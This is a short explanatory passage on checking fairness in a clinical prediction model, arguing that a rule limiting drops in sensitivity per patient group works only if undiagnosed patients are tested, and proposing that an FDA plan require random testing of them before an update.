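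A rule that forbids a result works only if someone can detect that result. A rule that sensitivity may not fall by more than 5 points in any group would protect these patients if the test includes the ones whom doctors missed. If the check used the hospital's records, it would depend on five patients in every thousand.

A required process can close that gap by specifying where the labels come from. None of the three rules requires testing patients whom doctors did not suspect were ill, but a manufacturer could write that requirement into an FDA plan now. The plan might allow lower predictions for a group only after staff had tested a random sample of its undiagnosed members. At the interpreter hospital, 45 of the 245 undiagnosed patients in the group are ill, so testing 50 of them would find about nine cases and stop the update.
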